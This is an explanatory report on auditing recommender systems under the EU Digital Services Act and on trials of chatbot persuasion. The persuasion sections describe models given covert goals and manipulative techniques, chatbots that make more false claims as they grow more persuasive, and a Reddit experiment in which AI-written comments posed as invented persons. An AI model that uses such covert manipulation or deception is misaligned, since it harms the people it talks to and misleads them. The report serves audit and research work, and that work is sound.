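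The gap on TikTok has a different explanation. When Bekavac and Mayer looked for the recorded videos again in February and March 2025, between 18% and 23% had been deleted or had otherwise become unavailable. That would account for most of the missing quarter, so TikTok was probably not withholding many videos that were still online. The loss is still serious for an auditor, because harmful videos are among those that moderators remove. Roughly a third to two-fifths of the missing videos had already reached 100,000 plays. TikTok's terms also require researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever has disappeared, so an auditor can lose evidence after collecting it.

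The share of data fields is a crude measure, because many fields are useless to an auditor. The Instagram count comes from a single post, and the TikTok count from another team's comparison in 2023. But the fields missing from Meta's interface include *integrity_review_decision* and *should_have_sharing_friction*. Their names suggest that they record moderation decisions and attempts to slow a post's spread. An auditor would need that information to check whether Meta acts on a risk.

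Usage limits also restrict audits. Each simulated account received 200 to 300 posts a day, in about an hour of use. An auditor who had to look up every post separately would use up Meta's weekly allowance on three to five days of one account's feed. The most commented post had about 3.2 million comments, which would take more than six weeks to collect. Livestreams and Stories (Instagram posts that vanish after a day) never appear in the interfaces.

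In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that both companies were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Even complete access to public data would show only what people posted. An auditor needs non-public data to learn what the recommender showed to 15-year-olds.

### Applying for non-public data

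The procedure for vetted researchers is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a delegated act (a set of detailed rules under the DSA) in force since 29 October 2025. An application to study whether a video app steers teenagers towards extreme diets would go through six stages:

1. **Choosing the data.** Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request data that the catalogues omit. This is important because, as Bruns reports, Weller found the catalogues superficial. The act's examples of suitable data include what individuals have seen, the information used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different users. The auditor might request weekly counts of diet videos shown to accounts with a stated age of 15, and the results of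 any test of changes to teenagers' feeds.
2. **Meeting the conditions.** Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator, lists seven. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must show that they need the data for the period requested and that the research concerns systemic risk in the EU, and they must commit to publishing the results free of charge. A request for counts is easier to justify than a request for each teenager's viewing history.
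3. **Submitting the application.** Researchers use an EU portal and can choose the coordinator in their own country or in the platform's. Only the platform's coordinator can decide. That usually means Ireland, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).
4. **Waiting for the decision.** The coordinator has 80 working days, or about four months, and can extend this if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a *reasoned request*, which orders access and sets the conditions.
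5. **Dealing with objections.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information. It must propose an alternative. The platform can also ask for mediation, which does not bind the coordinator.
6. **Using the data.** The coordinator may require researchers to work in a secure environment. The platform must supply documentation, such as explanations of the data fields, and cannot restrict the researchers' software unless the coordinator's conditions allow it.

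The delegated act largely resolves the trade-secret objection. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyse the data without taking a copy.

The procedure had produced almost nothing by the autumn of 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) gives the latest official count, 49 applications by 19 May 2026. In mid-September, Weller said that coordinators had not approved any. If so, no platform had yet received a reasoned request to contest. Eighty working days from 19 May end in early September, so the coordinators had presumably refused applications, extended deadlines or sent applications back for more work. Neither the Commission nor the coordinators appear to have published totals for approvals or refusals by December.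 A platform that receives a request and thinks the researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (republished by Mondaq).

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) detail the refusal of their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven conditions, apparently all except funding and research purpose. Even the proof that the applicants worked at universities failed, because the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

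Goanta and Iamnitchi prepared the application as they would a grant proposal. They now advise researchers to treat it as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. If several universities take part, they also need contracts that settle who is liable for a data breach. Some of the failures may have been due to bad timing, since the team applied before the regulators had published much guidance. By December 2026, Coimisiún na Meán was on the third version of its guidance. In Ireland, a refused applicant has 14 days to request a review, according to the Law Reform Commission's revised text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009*.

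An auditor with a deadline should not depend on inside access. It makes sense to start with simulated accounts and donated data while applying for the records that outsiders cannot collect.

### Reading X's code backwards

In 2023, X became the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in substantial detail, and it released a major update in September 2025. Both releases were voluntary, and they let Bekavac and Mayer test how much an outsider can learn from code. The 2025 release has about 615,000 lines, which makes reading it from start to finish impractical, and even a full reading would not reveal the settings that X keeps elsewhere.

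Their method, the *backwards walk*, starts with the finished feed and follows each decision back to its origin:

1. List the components to inspect, using X's help pages and its staff's public posts. These statements guide the search but do not count as evidence.
2. Start at the code that assembles the For You feed and find where it uses each component.
3. Check *reachability*, meaning whether the feed's current code ever calls the component. If not, set it aside.
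4. Trace the component's inputs until they end inside the release or lead out of it.
5. Classify the component and record every missing input as a *dead end*.

Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude Opus models to trace references between files, and checked every claim against the code themselves.

The 2025 update rebuilt the feed but left three old versions of its assembly code in place. By Bekavac and Mayer's count, this abandoned code refers to 36 settings that the release no longer defines. One of them used to exempt verified authors from a rule that limited how far posts could spread beyond an author's followers. Without the reachability check, an auditor would have reported 36 false gaps and might have wrongly accused X of still exempting verified authors. But the check covers only the published code, so it cannot prove which parts X runs.

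Bekavac and Mayer sort the components that remain into four classes:

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The rule that removes posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings X uses | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts |
| III: interface only | A call to an outside service, and the kind of answer it returns | The labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
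| IV: opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

### One reply on its way to the feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes with a reply that the system could recommend to a user who does not follow its author. The author has X's paid blue checkmark.

About 35 sources can supply posts from unfollowed accounts, and settings outside the code determine which of them run (Class II). The reply has to be less than 48 hours old and new to the user (Class I). The system then looks up further information, including the author's checkmark and, if X has switched this on, Grok's labels (Class III). An external model called Navi predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement (Class III), and the system combines these predictions into a base score *S* using weights that aren't in the release (Class II).

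Two reductions follow. The system multiplies the score by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

final score = 0.75 × 0.75 × S = 0.5625 × S

A reply with a base score of 0.80 would end up with 0.45 and rank below an original post scoring 0.46 from a followed account. To match such a post, a reply would need a base score about 1.8 times the post's score.

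This is not necessarily the penalty X applies, because each 0.75 is a default that X can override. If X used 0.9 for both, the combined factor would be 0.81. All 30 ranking weights default to zero, which would give every post a base score of zero and leave the feed with no order. X must therefore override at least some of its defaults, but the code does not show whether the two 0.75 values are among them.

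X has disclosed real weights at other times. A file published with the 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. The lower reply weight that Li and Gao report is from August 2026, after the September 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer audited. Bekavac and Mayer also did not analyse the separate, rewritten recommender that X published in January 2026, so their findings may not apply to the feed that users see now.

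### The 13 dead ends

The live code depends on 13 things that the release does not contain:

| Group | Missing items | What an auditor cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Models and scores | The Navi ranking model; an alternative model, Phoenix; the services that measure how well a post fits a user's interests; the data and settings behind authors' reputation scores | How the system turns facts about a post into a score |
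| Grok | The prompts and model that produce the labels; the labels' definitions; the identities of its topic categories | Why a post counts as spam or low quality |
| Lists and products kept elsewhere | The source of the evergreen table; the index of evergreen videos; the origin of the gold, grey and legacy verification marks; the product behind the feed's video carousel | Who selects content or accounts for special treatment, and by what criteria |
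| Settings | The values of the 30 ranking weights; the switches for Grok, Phoenix, the evergreen routes and logging | What the system rewards, and which parts of it run |

The last group would be the easiest for X to supply, because it could publish those values without releasing any model. An auditor could then see which reactions the feed rewards.

Even with these gaps, the code can help turn a vague suspicion into a precise question. One concern is that X sells reach along with its checkmark. The first 2023 release multiplied verified authors' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other users. The 2025 release has no such multipliers, but the checkmark is still an input to Navi, which could use it to raise or lower a score. A vetted researcher could test this directly by asking X to score matching posts with and without the checkmark.

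The code can also support a company's account of its system. Grok can label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or scoring step that uses it. But the system can log how many posts with each label it served to a user, along with the user's ID. This logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what X does with the results.

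### When a language model makes the judgement

The 2023 release included the training code for a model that detected abusive posts, along with its eight labels. The model's weights and data were missing, but a researcher with further access could have examined how it separated abuse from other posts. In the 2025 release, Grok can attach 13 kinds of annotation to each post, including a spam label and a "slop" score. Four filters can remove posts based on these annotations, which also feed into ranking. An auditor can read the code for the filters but cannot see how Grok assigns the annotations.

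Even if X published Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor could not be sure of reproducing the label that led to a removal, because a language model may give a different answer when someone runs it again on the same post. X produces each post's annotations once and stores them, so an auditor should ask for a sample of the stored labels and have people label the same posts by hand. Comparing the two sets would show how often Grok misses spam and how often it flags legitimate posts.

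### Checking what the company provides

Operators can mislead auditors, deliberately or by mistake, by omitting records from a dataset or supplying results from their more flattering experiments. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders also cannot confirm that published code is the code the platform runs. Auditors who rely on inside access therefore also need to collect their own sample, without telling the operator which accounts are theirs.

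The auditor checks a dataset by searching it for every item in the independent sample. The audit of the research interfaces used this method, as did Mosnar and colleagues when they found likes and follows missing from TikTok's records of their test accounts.

The sample doesn't have to be huge. If a share *q* of records is missing at random, the chance that *n* independently chosen items will all be present is:

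(1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of posts were missing, the chance of finding all 300 posts in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds all 300 can therefore be about 95% confident that less than 1% is missing. Three hundred posts from one account would be weaker evidence, because they resemble each other. The result also applies only to the kinds of posts in the sample. A company that left out everything its moderators had removed would pass if the auditor had recorded none of those posts.

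Auditors can run a similar test on published code wherever it contains a fixed rule. According to X's 2025 release, no post older than 48 hours should get through the main ranking process. If simulated accounts recorded older posts in the resulting feed, other than advertisements and posts in the video carousel, the running system would differ from the release. An innocent update might explain the difference, but the auditor would know not to rely on the released code.

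Internal experiments are harder to check because outsiders never saw the feeds the company compared. An auditor can ask for a complete list of the experiments on a feature, with their dates, before choosing which results to request. If the list shows no change to teenagers' recommendations in a week when the auditor's own accounts suddenly began receiving different videos, the company should explain the discrepancy.

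## Testing whether a chatbot persuades or manipulates

A chatbot's messages do not reveal whether anyone changed their mind, so measuring its efficacy takes a trial with real people.

### The basic trial

Suppose an auditor wants to know how far a chatbot can move people towards a proposal to charge cars for entering a city centre. The trial has four steps:

1. Participants rate their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100.
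2. The auditor randomly assigns each person either to a conversation in which the chatbot argues for the charge or to a control condition.
3. Everyone rates the proposal again.
4. The auditor offers an action with a real cost, such as giving part of the participation fee to a group that campaigns for the charge.

The main result is the average treatment effect (ATE):

ATE = average final rating after the conversation − average final rating in the control group

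Suppose each group has 400 people and an average starting rating of 45. The chatbot group's average rises 11 points to 56, and the control group's rises 2 points to 47 without the persuasive conversation, so the effect is 9 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(30²/400 + 30²/400), or about 4.2 points. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the margin by √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44, reducing it to about 1.8 points.

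The same subtraction works for actions. If 18% of the chatbot group donate and 12% of the control group do, the effect is 6 percentage points. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which here is (0.18 ÷ 0.82) ÷ (0.12 ÷ 0.88), or 1.6. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The share of donors is 50% higher in the chatbot group, though readers often take an odds ratio of 1.6 to mean 60% higher. The gap between the two figures grows as the action becomes more common.

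The effect a trial measures depends on its control group. If the control group chats about a neutral topic, the trial measures the whole effect of the persuasive conversation, but if the group reads the same arguments on a page, it measures only what the conversation adds.

Because the ATE cannot separate persuasion from manipulation, the auditor also has to check the transcripts for manipulative techniques and false claims.

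### Google DeepMind's trials of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 participants. Each study covered one of three domains (public policy, finance or health) in one of three countries (the UK, the US or India). Participants gave their view of a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements.

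About a third of the participants then read information cards that favoured one option. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a covert goal of promoting one option. Under *explicit steering*, Gemini had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

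Afterwards, participants could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could give up or risk part of their bonus. The non-profits, funds and supplements were made up. Participants learned this in a debriefing that ended with a mandatory quiz.

The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. The odds ratio relative to the cards is in brackets. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Flipped" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint. Bold marks a significant difference from the cards after correction for multiple tests.

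| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | **55% (1.39)** | **56% (1.46)** |
| Policy: flipped | 31% | **46% (1.83)** | **49% (2.10)** |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | **39% (1.25)** | **40% (1.34)** |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | **42% (3.53)** | **49% (4.76)** |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | **62% (3.05)** | **65% (3.44)** |
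| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | **60% (1.38)** | **62% (1.52)** |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | **50% (0.73)** | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | **55% (1.42)** |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini had by far the largest effects in finance, but the cards there were weak, strengthening the views of only 17% of readers, compared with 58% in health, where the cards were reviews by other users. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be partly due to its safety training. A model that passes a test on health advice could therefore still be highly persuasive about investments.

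Another weakness of the investment result is that participants staked their bonus on whatever allocation they had chosen, even if Gemini had argued against it. The rise from 52% to about 60% could mean that the conversation made people more confident in their own choice without persuading them to adopt Gemini's.

### Why propensity did not predict efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity only in the policy conversations. A language model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Despite this gap, the share of opponents who changed sides did not differ significantly between the two conditions (49% in one and 46% in the other).

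The type of cue may matter more than the number of cues. Attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt their sources of information correlated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less. These correlations do not prove that frightening people backfires, because Gemini may have tried fear on people who were already resisting.

The cue counts are uncertain because the model that labelled the cues was correct on 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of mostly borderline ones. In finance and health, where nobody counted the cues, explicit steering strengthened beliefs significantly more than non-explicit steering, so propensity and efficacy may still be related in some settings.

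Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one region may not apply in another. But the comparisons combined all the conditions, including the cards, so they show that Indian participants behaved differently, for example by donating more often, not that Gemini influenced them more or less. An auditor would have to calculate Gemini's effect separately for each country to show a difference in influence.

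### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Most models shifted opinion by roughly 6 to 12 points compared with a control group, and a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

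| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | +3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| Information about the person | +0.4 |

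With the draft-picking method, a small open model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Auditors therefore cannot assume that only the biggest models need testing.

The successful changes all put more checkable claims into the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A later trial, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. In it, AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

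Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. Fact-checking rated 81% of the 466,769 claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. Combining the most persuasive settings produced an estimated effect of 15.9 points and 22 claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate.

The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer could therefore make a chatbot more persuasive and less truthful without intending it to lie. An audit of persuasion needs its own fact-checking, since participants' complaints won't reveal the problem. In the trial against debaters, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of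 the claims were false.

### Voters in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that campaigned for real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election, and ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

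The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. In the United States, support for each candidate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the chatbot favoring that candidate than among those who had talked to the opponent's. The gap was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they aren't comparable to effects measured against a neutral control. In the US experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot raised intended votes for Harris by 2.1 points compared with before the conversation.

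In Canada, the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his intended vote by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when it was instructed to avoid facts and evidence. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. An auditor who tested only one side's chatbot could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

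The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not occur in real political settings. The trials also measured what people said they would do and did not check how they voted.

### Changing minds and prompting action

An audit that measures only beliefs may misidentify the most influential chatbot. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

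The chatbot versions that changed the most minds did not gather the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures (+16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies gathered the most signatures (+23.7 points). Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already had.

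Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Either way, an auditor who is worried about people's behavior should measure it directly.

### Why findings on personalisation conflict

Many people fear that a chatbot will use what it knows about someone to find the argument that will persuade them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) both tested this, as did two of the teams already discussed. Their results seem to conflict.

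| Study | What the AI used | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Personality or political ideology | Generic AI messages | More persuasive |
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | Demographic details | Human debaters | More persuasive |
| Argyle and colleagues | Details for targeting a message | A generic AI message | Not clearly more persuasive |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial views and, in some versions, demographic data | The same AI without them | +0.43 points, on top of 8.5 |

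The findings conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons and measure different outcomes. A personalised AI that beats human debaters may win because it is an AI, so that result alone doesn't show how much the personal details helped. Matz and colleagues relied partly on how persuasive people found a message, which *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats as separate from whether their attitudes changed.

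In Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment, switching off personalisation made no significant difference to which candidate people chose, but it weakened the chatbot's effect on the intention to vote among one candidate's supporters.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports another much-cited result, that tailored conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for two months. The effect is large and lasting, but the figure does not show how much of it came from the tailoring.

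The small estimate is the best current one for political opinions, because it comes from the largest sample and compares the same chatbots with and without the personal information. It applies to conversations of a few minutes in which the chatbot has a stranger's survey answers. These trials did not test an assistant that has handled someone's messages, health worries and finances for a year and so knows far more about that person.

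### Benchmarks and simulated users

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers often use tests that don't involve people. The simplest is a single-turn benchmark, in which the model answers a fixed set of prompts and a judge scores each answer. DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, uses 660 prompts to test for manipulative design patterns, such as flattering users or trying to keep them talking. Developers can use it to compare many models in a day and detect changes between versions. But manipulation often develops over several exchanges, and a single-turn benchmark cannot test whether the model would press harder after a user refuses.

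A simulated user makes longer conversations possible. For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios, mostly with an AI model's help, in which a person seeks advice about a purchase, a relationship or a career. GPT-4o played the person for four turns against each of 13 models. Another GPT-4o model then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite similar general ability, which suggests that developers can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative. These scores do not measure spontaneous behaviour, because every scenario gave the model an objective in a hidden instruction.

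Simulated users also seem to react differently from people. Yue and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between a conversation's manipulation score and the simulated user's resistance, so more manipulation seemed to work much better. Akbulut and colleagues found no such consistent link with real people. Yue and colleagues averaged their results into 65 groups, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. A more basic problem is that one language model's responses to another are not evidence of how people respond.

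Simulating participants can even distort the count of manipulative messages. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing a manipulative cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They attribute the rise to differences between how real and simulated people converse, although they were also able to give Gemini more adversarial instructions when no real person would see the replies.

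Simulated users are still useful for finding situations in which a model becomes manipulative, which the auditor can then test on people. They are a poor basis for estimating how often a model manipulates real users or whether the manipulation works.

### Effects over months of use

These cheaper tests can't measure whether an effect lasts, and most human trials stop after one session. In trials with follow-ups, much of the effect faded. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on charitable donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

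These figures describe what remains of a single conversation, whereas many people use the same chatbot every day. If each conversation moves someone by *e* points and a share *k* of any earlier shift survives until the next one, the total shift levels off at:

total shift = e ÷ (1 − k)

If a monthly conversation moves people 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later, the total is about 17 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, *k* is about 0.81 and the total is more than 50. That is hardly credible, because the tenth conversation on a subject would probably move people less than the first, by an amount that a single-session trial cannot measure.

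The longer experiments so far have looked mostly at people's relationship with the chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model every day for five days. Some models had access to earlier conversations or the person's survey answers, and others had neither. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. If trust grows with use, a test based on one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate how much a familiar one can influence people.

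A proper test would randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant for several months, measure their beliefs at intervals, and follow up after they stop using it. The developer is in the best position to run this test because it already has regular users and can withhold a change from some of them. The developer would also need the users' consent.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

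Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificial setting of a survey by experimenting on people without their knowledge. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted more than 1,700 comments there without disclosing that an AI had written them.

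In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For others, a second model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their previous posts. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the study. The draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

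The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unworkable and that the risk was important enough to justify proceeding without it. This argument is weak. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their persuasive effect in experiments, so secrecy may add little. Secrecy also prevented the team from screening out vulnerable people or debriefing everyone who had read the comments. It did not produce a clean comparison with human commenters either, because they chose which posts to answer.

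Researchers can use some deception in studies that people have agreed to join. Akbulut and colleagues misled consenting participants about the non-profits and supplements, and the participants learned the truth at the end. Ethical limits also leave a gap in the evidence, because the EU's ban on manipulative AI depends on "significant harm", which researchers cannot deliberately cause. They can measure small changes in belief and spending, and the auditor then has to judge whether larger changes are likely.

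### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The developers disagree about whether to include persuasion among these abilities.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in it. The April 2025 version removed the category. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures address some of the harm, but they do not commit the company to measuring how persuasive a new model is before releasing it.

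Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below this threshold, and Akbulut and colleagues' paper on their trials explains the methods behind that assessment. But the published threshold contains no number, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model that triples the odds of an investor changing funds is close to the limit.

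The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic recognised the risk but said the ability to persuade was not yet well enough understood to include.

Companies revise these documents often, so an auditor should judge a model against the version in force at the model's release, and check whether the company has dropped a test it promised in an earlier version.

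## What the EU Digital Services Act requires of recommender systems

Unlike the safety frameworks that AI developers can rewrite when they like, the DSA binds any company that offers an online platform to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and shows it to the public, such as a social network, a video app or a marketplace. All but small companies have basic duties. Very large online platforms and search engines (VLOPs and VLOSEs), which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties, and the European Commission supervises them directly.

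### Duties of online platforms

| Article | What the platform must do | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Avoid interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely | Screen recordings, and trials in which the design misleads people or changes what they choose |
| 26(1) | Label every advertisement, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and give the main targeting criteria | An advertisement that reaches a test account without these details |
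| 26(3) and 28(2) | Show no advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or religion, or on profiling of users it is reasonably certain are minors | Targeting settings and delivery logs, supported by tests with matched accounts |
| 27(1) and (2) | State in its terms, in plain language, the most significant ranking criteria and the reasons for their relative importance | A signal that clearly changes the feed in a test but does not appear in the terms |
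| 27(3) | Let users switch between the available ways of ordering a feed, at any time and from the feed itself | A recording of a switch that is hard to find or does not work |

Article 25 has a large exception for practices already covered by EU data-protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It also concerns interfaces, so it fits a misleading button better than a ranking formula. Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, argues for a wider reading, in which a platform may be manipulating people if it ranks by their impulsive clicks and gives them no meaningful way to say what they would choose on reflection. To support that reading, an auditor would need evidence that people do not want what the feed selects. Milli and colleagues' experiment on Twitter provides some initial evidence, since users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose.

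Outsiders rarely know who paid for a video, so an auditor testing compliance with Article 26 can buy a small advertising campaign and check whether the label, the payer and the targeting criteria appear correctly on the accounts that receive it. Profiling is harder to prove from outside. If a 15-year-old's account sees advertisements for protein powder, the platform may have profiled the user, or the advertiser may have paid to appear beside fitness videos regardless of who was watching. An auditor could tell which from the platform's delivery logs.

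A platform can explain its ranking accurately and still give users very little information. In the earlier example of the road question and the puppy, "we rank posts by predicted likes, reposts and replies" is accurate whether a reply has a weight of 10 or 5, but changing that weight reverses the order of the two posts. Article 27 does not expressly require platforms to publish weights, whereas US regulators required airline booking systems to do so in 1984. Sometimes the explanation is missing altogether. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) shows that Facebook's page on the main parameters of its notification recommenders was blank until an update in March 2025.

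Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, tested the duty to offer an accessible switch in court by suing Meta under Articles 25, 27 and 38 over the feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. According to Fabbri, the group argued that the option was hard to find and that each app returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened it or moved between its sections. A screen recording can prove either point. In October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and lasting, and Meta said it would appeal.

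### Further duties of very large services

| Article | What the service must do | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them | Company data or outside research pointing to a risk that the assessment ignores, or a launch that came before the assessment |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Tests in which exposure to the harm stays the same after the measure takes effect |
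| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling | Different feeds, under this option, for accounts that follow the same people but have different viewing histories |
| 39 | Keep a searchable public archive of advertisements until a year after each last appeared | Advertisements seen by test accounts that the archive lacks or misdescribes |
| 42 | Publish content-moderation reports every six months, and its risk and audit reports after each yearly audit | A missing, late or incomplete report |

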